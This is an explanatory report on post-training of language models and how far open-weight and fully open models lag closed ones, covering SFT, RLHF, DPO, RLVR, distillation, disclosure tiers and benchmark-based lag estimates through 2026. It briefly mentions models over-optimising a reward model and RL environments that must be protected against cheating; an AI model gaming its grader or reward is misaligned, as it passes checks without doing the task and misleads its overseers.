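# The gap between open and closed post-training of language models

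## What is being compared, and what counts as open?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models in two broad phases. In pretraining, the first and usually the larger phase, the model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. This produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep most of their post-training methods and data private. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Meta, have published their models' weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) but only part of the training recipe. A few research groups publish everything. How far open post-training lags behind closed post-training therefore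 depends a good deal on which of these developers count as open.

### From base model to assistant

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts a typical pretraining run at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more and gives an example of the resulting model's output. When prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made from the same base model, outputs only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

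Post-training takes less computing than pretraining, but not a trivial amount. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2's reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Theory gives less guidance for post-training than for pretraining, so the team spent much of the nine days running each stage several times with different settings and testing the results.

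The two phases are also not sharply separated. The 47 days include "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions and worked reasoning that the team added to prepare the model for post-training. A strong base model may therefore already have some of the skill that people credit to post-training.

### The stages in order

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. As in pretraining, the model predicts each token of the example from the tokens before it, and training adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. By Lambert's count, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such pairs of prompts and answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose three-step recipe became the template for the field. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used 939,344 prompts, some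 from real users and volunteers and many from other language models.

For many requests, people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Preference training exploits this. It consumes preference data: records of which answer to a prompt a person, or increasingly another model, judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to these judgements. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the fitting assumes that

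P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a lead of two points gives A a chance of about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Since the reward model only approximates human judgement, a language model that pursues its scores too far can end up with answers that people dislike. Developers therefore maximise

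average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains on the stored pairs directly. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

−log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]),

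where A is the preferred answer, B the rejected one, π the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave to it. The loss falls when the probability of A rises, relative to its starting point, by more than that of B. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, which helps to explain its popularity with small teams. It has since faded from the leading recipes. Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, dates the change to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation with Lambert, he observes that nearly everyone except the Olmo team now feeds preferences into the reward of a reinforcement learning stage instead.

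Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers can be checked without a judge. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code against tests, and the model earns a fixed reward only if the check succeeds. Lambert and colleagues coined the term for the last stage of Tülu 3, and DeepSeek then made the method central to R1. RLVR requires problems with checkable answers and reliable graders. It also takes a lot of computing, because the model has to write many attempts, often long ones.

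Agent training extends the idea from single answers to long tasks. The model works inside an RL environment, which combines a task, the tools to attempt it and an automatic grader. It might search a collection of documents over many steps, or repair a faulty program, before the grader grades the attempt. This stage requires computing power for the long attempts and environments that someone has to build and protect against cheating. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, presents a small research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments and a framework that generates such environments automatically.

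During 2026, developers commonly added a further stage that merges several specialist models into one. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the most prominent form, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or output probabilities of another. A developer first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. A general student model then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those of the relevant specialist. This method requires the specialists and the computing power to run them alongside the student.

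Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo Flash v2 in January 2026, using about six teachers, and the developers of DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra have used more than ten. Lambert and Timbers attribute the shift partly to the fact that a single run on mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually improves one skill while making another worse. Separate teams can also build specialists in parallel. Not all developers use the method. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialists but combined them through SFT on their written reasoning. "Distillation" can also mean training on the answers of a competitor's closed model, and Timbers suspects that Chinese laboratories do both.

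Few real pipelines run these stages once, in this order. Meta took Llama 3 through six rounds, each time sampling several answers per prompt, keeping those that a reward model scored highest, and repeating SFT and DPO. DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning twice for R1. The fully open recipes are simpler. Tülu 3 goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the Olmo team kept that sequence for its reasoning model. In his conversation with Timbers, Lambert attributes this largely to staffing, because Ai2 could not expand its organisation the way a company can. He thinks the three-stage recipe still produced results close to those of industry practice in 2024, but no longer represents how frontier laboratories train reasoning models and agents. Lambert and Timbers are describing their own work when they discuss Olmo, but they have to infer what closed laboratories do, mostly from the reports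 that open-weight developers publish.

### Three tiers of disclosure

A fully open recipe includes the weights, training data, code and method, so that others can repeat the training. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, however much or little its developer discloses about the training. A closed model is available only through its developer's product or API, or through a licensed host. The tiers differ most on data, which is covered in the middle rows below.

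| | Fully open recipe (Tülu 3, Olmo 3) | Open-weight model (DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Llama) | Closed model (Claude, GPT, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technical report | Full recipe, stage by stage | Usually; outlines stages and methods | Mainly test results and safety; little on training |
| SFT data | Yes | No | No |
| Preference data | Yes | No | No |
| RL environments | Prompts and graders for RLVR | No full set | No |
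| Code | Data processing, training and evaluation | Code to run the model; some developers add parts of the training code | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | After each post-training stage; for Olmo 3 also during pretraining | In some cases the base model | No |

Even the left-hand column needs qualification. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining data Meta has not released, so only its post-training is open. Lambert and colleagues also generated part of their training data with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That data is public, but only those companies can inspect the models that generated it. Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 and updated as Olmo 3.1 the following month, is open from the start of pretraining. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents five fully open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, but these are base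 models, so they provide no direct evidence about post-training.

Developers in the middle column vary widely in what they release. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a 2026 commentary from an industry analyst firm, credits DeepSeek with going furthest among the developers it discusses by publishing reinforcement learning code and distillation scripts, though not the full pipeline. Meta released scripts for fine-tuning Llama, but not the code used to train it.

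Downloadable models also differ in their licences. In a non-binding typology, the G7 digital ministers (2026) use "Open Weights AI" only for models under an open-source licence and "Weights Available AI" for those with restrictions on use. The distinction matters little for comparing post-training, because a developer can release weights under a permissive licence without disclosing how it trained the model.

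The most widely cited standard comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which also maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. Its 2024 definition for AI requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. It does not require all the data. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer may withhold medical records and other material that it cannot lawfully share, provided that it describes in detail what the material is and how it was obtained. The description must also cover labelling procedures, which for post-training would presumably include who compared the answers in the preference data and under what instructions.

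Popular models do not meet even this standard. In August 2026, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). RedMonk used the G7's typology to classify 68 models. It found that 28 were closed and 40 were downloadable, but none of the 40 qualified as open source.

Both results depend on how the samples were drawn. RedMonk left out Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, which come with data and code, because it considered them uncompetitive with the rest. OLMo and Pythia had both passed when volunteers tried out the OSI's definition, although the OSI does not treat those trials as certification. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss national model whose makers released weights, data and training code. Fully open models therefore exist, but people who say that open models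 have caught up mostly have other models in mind.

### Two gaps

There are therefore two gaps to measure, one between fully open recipes and open-weight models and another between open-weight and closed models. Most published figures cover only the second, though their labels often obscure this. For example, when Mozilla announced the first edition of its report, it said that "open source AI" had crossed a threshold and that the performance gap with systems such as ChatGPT and Claude had narrowed to 3%. But the report uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it states otherwise.

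Even if an open-weight model matches a closed one on every test, its developer may have bought expert-written answers, built many private environments or trained on a closed model's outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can fine-tune an open-weight model extensively but cannot reproduce it from scratch without its training code and data. Matching scores would therefore show that two largely undisclosed pipelines give similar results. They would not show that published methods are good enough for a university group to come close to either model.

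This was already the case in 2024. Lambert and colleagues noted that on 20 November of that year, none of the top fifty models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, had public post-training data.

Open-weight releases still add to public knowledge. Their technical reports are the main source of what outsiders know about reinforcement learning at scale and about merging specialist models, and Tülu 3 combined partial details from companies' reports with academic research. Such reports can narrow the gap in method, but they do much less for a group that lacks the data and environments.

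The two gaps are also measured differently. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3.1 Think mainly with open-weight models of similar size. It scores higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) but lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (57.5 to 67.3). Comparisons of open-weight with closed models usually take the strongest model on each side regardless of size, and the strongest open-weight models are many times larger than Olmo. Adding the two measured gaps would therefore not give the distance from a fully open recipe to the best closed model.

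## How far behind are open-weight models, and how is the lag calculated?

Analysts measure how far open-weight models are behind closed models in both time and points. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores on the same date. Most estimates for 2026 put the lag at two to six months. The estimates vary partly because analysts calculate the lag in different ways.

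### Looking back and looking forward

A backward-looking lag starts from the best open-weight model on some date and goes back to the day when a closed model first reached its score. A forward-looking lag starts from a closed model's score and runs until an open-weight model reaches it. If O(t) is the best open-weight score on date t and C(t) the best closed one, then

score gap on date t = C(t) − O(t),

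backward lag on date t = t − (first date with a closed score of at least O(t)),

forward lag at score s = (first date with an open-weight score of at least s) − (first date with a closed score of at least s).

The two lags can differ widely on the same data. Suppose one closed model scores 100 on 1 January and another scores 110 on 1 April. The first open-weight model to pass 100 arrives on 1 May with a score of 104. The forward lag at 100 is four months, the time open-weight developers took to catch the January model. The backward lag is only one month, because no closed model had reached 104 before 1 April. If nobody releases a model in May, the backward lag grows to two months by 1 June. The forward lag at 100 stays at four months, and the forward lag at 110 cannot be calculated until an open-weight model reaches that score. An average of forward lags therefore leaves out the closed scores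 that no open-weight model has matched, which are usually the most recent.

Three analyses give different but compatible results for how far Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was behind closed models. A study by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported by TIME, found that the model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 71 days behind at its release, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In a later analysis, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with the leading closed model of that summer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it treated small differences in score as ties.

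### Epoch's procedure for 2026

The most detailed published procedure comes from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 estimated the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind the index. It resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. It assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, with values fitted to match the observed results as closely as possible. Two AI models' scores can then be compared even if the models weren't tested on all the same benchmarks.

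The estimate covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and works as follows:

1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by then.
2. Draw a random sample, with replacement, from the full set of benchmark results and refit the index to it. Many repetitions give many slightly different estimates for each model. Statisticians call these bootstrap samples.
3. Within each sample, compare the open-weight model with every earlier record holder. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, count it as having plausibly caught up with that record holder.
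4. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was a model that passes this test, and count the days since then.
5. Average the result over all days in the period.

The comparison in step 3 is paired. Both models' estimates come from the same sample, so a sample that happens to contain many easy questions affects both.

The average lag was four months, but this figure depends heavily on the 5% criterion, which favors the open-weight model when the comparison is uncertain. The criterion is more lenient when scores are noisy, because a poorly measured model wins more samples by chance. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

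The two criteria can give different lags, as they do for 28 May, the last day of the period. The best open-weight model was then Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with an estimate of 151.6. The closed frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so the lag on the strict criterion was 191 days, or a little over six months. But the uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so the 5% criterion could also count it as level with some models released after Gemini 3 Pro. The four-month figure measures how recently the two sides were statistically indistinguishable, and the six-month figure is better for estimating when closed models most likely passed the open-weight level.

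The score gap needs no such test, because release dates are known exactly. It averaged 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 (150.0) to GPT-5.5 (158.2). The unit is arbitrary, but by Epoch AI's rough conversion, 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR when the index launched. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla found a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026. It also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from its own fit to METR's data, which implies that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That is fairly close to the doubling implied by a 5-point gap.

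Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train for, and because closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The lag can also be longer in particular fields than it is overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities.

### The same model at 52, 64 and 93 days

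Averages hide how much a backward-looking lag changes between releases. Raschka's analysis, published on 3 December 2026, shows these changes because it counts the lag in days. It uses the Progress Index, which is described in *AI Trends* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Like the ECI, the Progress Index applies item response theory to results from many tests, but points on the two scales are not comparable.

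For each major open-weight release, Raschka counts back from the day the weights became public to the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed and Kimi still led all open-weight models. The score gap that day was 31 points, because Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the closed record to 368.

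The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to The Next Web, but at first only through its own service. Using that date, the lag was 52 days, which measures how quickly Moonshot caught up with Anthropic. People who wanted to download or fine-tune the model had to wait 64 days.

The lag is lowest on release day, then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch's daily average includes that growth, so Raschka's release-day figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's four months, or even with its six. Raschka's figures also vary considerably between developers. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch, while Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

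### Estimates since 2024

The earliest widely cited estimate is the Epoch AI study that TIME covered in November 2024. It found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark, which its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, summarised to TIME as about one year. In October 2025, Epoch switched to the ECI and averaged the forward-looking lag across all scores that both open and closed models had reached. It counted a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, was treated as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months.

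Other analyses have produced their own series of lag estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), compares models of all dates on one version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of test scores. It calculates a backward-looking lag for each of the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that set a new open record when they came out. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) does a similar calculation for 18 separate measures. *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was narrowest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

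| Period or date | Source | Scale | How the lag is calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch's study, in TIME | Separate benchmarks | Forward, from a closed score to the open model that matched it | 5 to 22 months; "about one year" overall |
| December 2024 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index v4.1 | Backward, at the release of DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 months, the widest in the series |
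| January 2025 | Raschka | Progress Index v1 | Backward, at the release of DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | Forward, averaged over scores; ties count | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), rounded to 3 in the headline; 7 points |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Backward, averaged over days; 5% criterion | 4 months, or 6 if strictly higher; 8 points |
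| 17 June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index v4.1 | Backward, for GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| 22 June 2026 | Dborin | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Backward, averaged over measures | Just under 5 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | METR time horizons | Fit to open and closed trends | About 4.4 months |
| 4 November and 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index v1 | Backward, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days, then 93 days |

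For the same weeks at the end of 2026, a report by the model-hosting company Hugging Face put open models 2 to 5 months behind closed ones, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Open source*.

The table is fairly good evidence that the lag was longer in 2023 and 2024 than it has been since. It is much less clear whether the lag has continued to shrink since early 2025. On the Intelligence Index, it fell from almost ten months at DeepSeek V3 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. But in the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was shortest at R1, well before the open-weight models of 2026. Averages of tests written in 2026 also measure older models poorly. As yaroslavvb notes, models from 2023 score so low on the present index that their order is partly noise.

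The increase in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Epoch AI describes the newer gap as slightly larger, but the earlier estimate is an average over a period of nearly three years, leaves out the closed-model scores that open models had not yet matched, and has an uncertainty interval that includes four months.

Score gaps fluctuate even more, and any single reading depends as much on whose model came out last as on the underlying distance. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, the best open-weight models scored 54 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 scored 60. On 17 June, after the index was revised, yaroslavvb recorded 51 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 60 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. By 1 September the gap had narrowed to three points, according to Mozilla, which observes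 that it resets with each release cycle.

### Does catch-up time halve with each era?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (SemiAnalysis, August 2026), the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up at an accelerating rate. They object to following one set of benchmarks over many years, because developers eventually master any benchmark and it then stops separating good models from better ones. Instead, they divide the history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they chose a few benchmarks, set the best result to 100 and averaged the rescaled scores. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era, and they conclude that this time halved from each era to the next.

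In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, roughly 17 months after OpenAI released that model to developers. In the second, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Three eras give only two ratios between successive lags, though, and both depend on which models mark the start and end of each lag.

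The third era is the clearest case. Cloutier and colleagues start it with Opus 4.5 because experts regarded that model as the first reliable agent. That is a sensible way to date the era, but it sets an easier target than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released less than three weeks later and which scored higher on the benchmarks the researchers had selected. Open-weight models needed 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, a 29% reduction from 8.5 months. With Opus 4.5, the reduction is 44%.

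The first era has a similar problem. Its last closed leader, GPT-4o, appeared in May 2024, and the article treats DeepSeek V3 as having matched it about seven and a half months later, in December (94.1 points to 95.5). Someone who compared that with the 8.5 months for o1-preview would conclude that open-weight models had slowed down slightly.

The lag also depends on the benchmarks. In Epoch AI's ECI scores from October 2025, DeepSeek's V3 update of 24 March 2025 is already ahead of o1-preview, by 136.2 to 134.6, so the second catch-up took at most 6.3 months. Epoch AI's May 2026 scores confirm that Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, so the third catch-up still took at most 4.8 months. But Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released six days before Opus 4.5, scores well above it, and no open-weight model had reached Gemini 3 Pro's estimated score by 28 May.

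The overall narrowing of the lag holds up better under these changes than the regular halving does. Matching GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo took well over a year, and no comparable catch-up since has taken as long. A regular halving would allow a forecast for the next era, but the evidence for it is thin. Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can train for public benchmarks, and they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite.

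They also consider whether closed laboratories now look slower because they spend longer on safety testing before release. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. If Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the related Fable 5 came out 114 days later. They infer that long waits are nothing new and do not explain the faster catch-up. Because of these waits, the gap between the laboratories' internal models could be several months longer than the lags in this literature, which all measure the time between releases.

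### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the backward-looking lag on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026, when an open-weight model would match the best closed one. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously and repeated the analysis for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available. The average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement in the main index came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately.

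On the predicted day, the open-weight frontier had not caught up on the Progress Index. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days and a score of 337, against 368 for the closed frontier. This result is closer to Dborin's flat line than to the falling one, but it does not strictly refute the forecast, because Dborin had extrapolated the Intelligence Index.

Nobody can now check the forecast on its original terms, because Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index. Version 4.1.1 combined nine tests, including GPQA Diamond (science questions), SciCode (scientific programming) and a test of reasoning over long documents. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, but five are new and four are revisions of earlier tests. The new tests include long office assignments and changes to real software projects. The three-point gap of 1 September comes from the older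 version, so a forecaster who watched only that index could have thought in early autumn that the prediction was nearly on course.

### The lag of fully open models

All the figures so far are for open-weight models. Fully open models are further behind, and their lag is harder to measure. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B Think, K2 Think V2 from the Institute of Foundation Models and the Swiss Apertus 70B Instruct share the top score of 89 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, which grades disclosure from 0 to 100. None of them has a score on the current Intelligence Index.

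Comparing Olmo 3 Think with models of similar strength gives a rough estimate of its place on the ECI. Ai2 (2025) called the model, released in November 2025, the strongest fully open reasoning model and described it as competitive with Alibaba's Qwen 3. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, the largest Qwen 3 model of April 2025 scores 135.5, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed on 12 September 2024. If Olmo 3 Think was about as capable as that Qwen 3 model, it was some 14 months behind the closed frontier at release. The lag was probably longer, since Ai2 compared its model mainly with a smaller Qwen 3. Unless K2 Think V2 or another fully open model has since scored better, the lag had grown to nearly 27 months by 3 December 2026. Ai2's Olmicro models are much too small to shorten it.

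Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, is close to fully open and has a direct score on the Intelligence Index. According to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, the company released training data, recipes and RL environments along with the weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier and smaller model in the family, 83 points for openness because Nvidia had shared much of its data but not all. Ultra scored 47.7 to 48.2 on the Intelligence Index, depending on the numerical format of its weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* lists the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, at 54 and the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, at 61, which puts Ultra about 6 and 13 points behind them.

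Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it scored 48 on the index early in 2026. Nemotron 3 Ultra therefore lagged by about six and a half months, nearly twice the 3.4 months of the best open-weight model later that June. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 550 billion parameters and Olmo 3.1 Think has 32 billion, so much of the difference between their lags may come from the resources behind them.

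## Why do different tests give different gaps?

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend heavily on the tests used. The 17-benchmark analysis that found the narrowest gap around DeepSeek R1 also compared public and private benchmarks. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

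### Public and private benchmarks

The researchers set threshold scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measure the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. They assign each gap to the release date of the open-weight model.

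Timing the gap at each score threshold tends to give longer lags than measuring how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's best score. An open-weight model that jumps from 20% to 40% on a test crosses several thresholds at once, and the threshold method includes the older gaps at the lower thresholds as well as the newest one. For example, Kimi K2.5 closed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but the researchers say the model was less than ten months behind.

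A "winner's curse" also lengthens the measured lag. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and because most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, closed models get more chances to cross early by luck. Missing results are another problem, because an untested model might have crossed first. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which crossings to reject for this reason, and sometimes overruled it, but only to accept crossings it had rejected.

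The scores vary in quality. For six of the 17 benchmarks, one independent evaluator tested every model the same way. For others, many scores come from the models' developers. About 70% of the results on GSM8K, an older set of school mathematics problems, come from technical reports by companies that used different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

Some of the private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and evaluators have sent ARC-AGI questions through closed developers' APIs. Any resulting advantage would go to closed models and make open models' lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is.

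Hosting could have the same effect. Evaluators often protect their questions by running Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Errors in a host's set-up can make a model perform slightly worse, and the evaluator may not notice. This problem mostly affects private benchmarks, so it could account for part of the difference between the two groups.

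The effect of keeping questions private is therefore probably smaller than the measured difference of about four months. The private and public benchmarks also test different skills. The lag was longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data don't show how much of that lag comes from secrecy and how much from the subject.

### GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks

A single evaluator can avoid some of these problems by running every model itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, did this for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The table below shows results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The last column compares the two models' odds, meaning the percentage a model gets right divided by the percentage it gets wrong.

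| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points | GPT-5.5's odds ÷ GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 96.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 | No errors by GPT-5.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5 | 79.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
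| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench | Cyber | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 | 3.7 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Software | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 | 5.0 |

The differences in mathematics and on GPQA Diamond are small largely because these tests are saturated. The leading models answer nearly every question correctly, so the tests can no longer separate them. GPT-5.5 made about half as many errors as GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, but the margin of error is about two points for each model, so that lead could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 on the same test, slightly below GLM-5.2, but was 19 points ahead of it on PortBench.

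GPT-5.5's lead is much larger on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, though both test programming. Saturation does not explain the difference, because GLM-5.2 is well short of a perfect score on each. In SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes reported bugs in 12 popular public code repositories. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

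Training aimed at public tests could produce this pattern, even if the developer never trains on the test questions. A developer can build thousands of RL environments in which a model fixes bugs in projects like those in the tests, and this may help much less with rewriting a whole program. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight models are optimised for benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

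But closed models may also be better at harder and longer tasks. The two cyber benchmarks support this explanation, because their questions are public and GLM-5.2 is still 19 and 31 points behind. However, Z.ai published no cyber results for the model, so it may not have trained the model for these tests. To separate the two explanations, we would need public and private versions of the same test at the same difficulty, which CAISI's set doesn't include.

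### Hosting, prompts and agent software

A faulty hosting setup probably didn't cause the PortBench gap. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. CAISI used a compressed version with 8-bit weights because this appears to be the version Z.ai offers its users.

Elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting the best performance from a model, is harder to rule out. When CAISI left out a prompt format that Z.ai recommended, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. The leading models differ by less than that on a saturated test.

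On agent tasks, the results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its successive attempts. CAISI used the same general-purpose harness for all models on most of these tasks. This makes the comparison consistent, but a developer may have trained its model for a different harness. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding software faults. The open-weight models did worse on harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap. It is unclear whether a good harness would do the same on PortBench.

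### CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI combines its benchmarks into one scale with a simpler form of item response theory than the ECI uses. For a model of capability θ and a task of difficulty δ,

P(model solves task) = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is again the logistic function. CAISI fits all these values together to the test results, then converts capability to a scale that works like the Elo ratings of chess players:

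difference in rating = 400 × log₁₀(odds for one model ÷ odds for the other).

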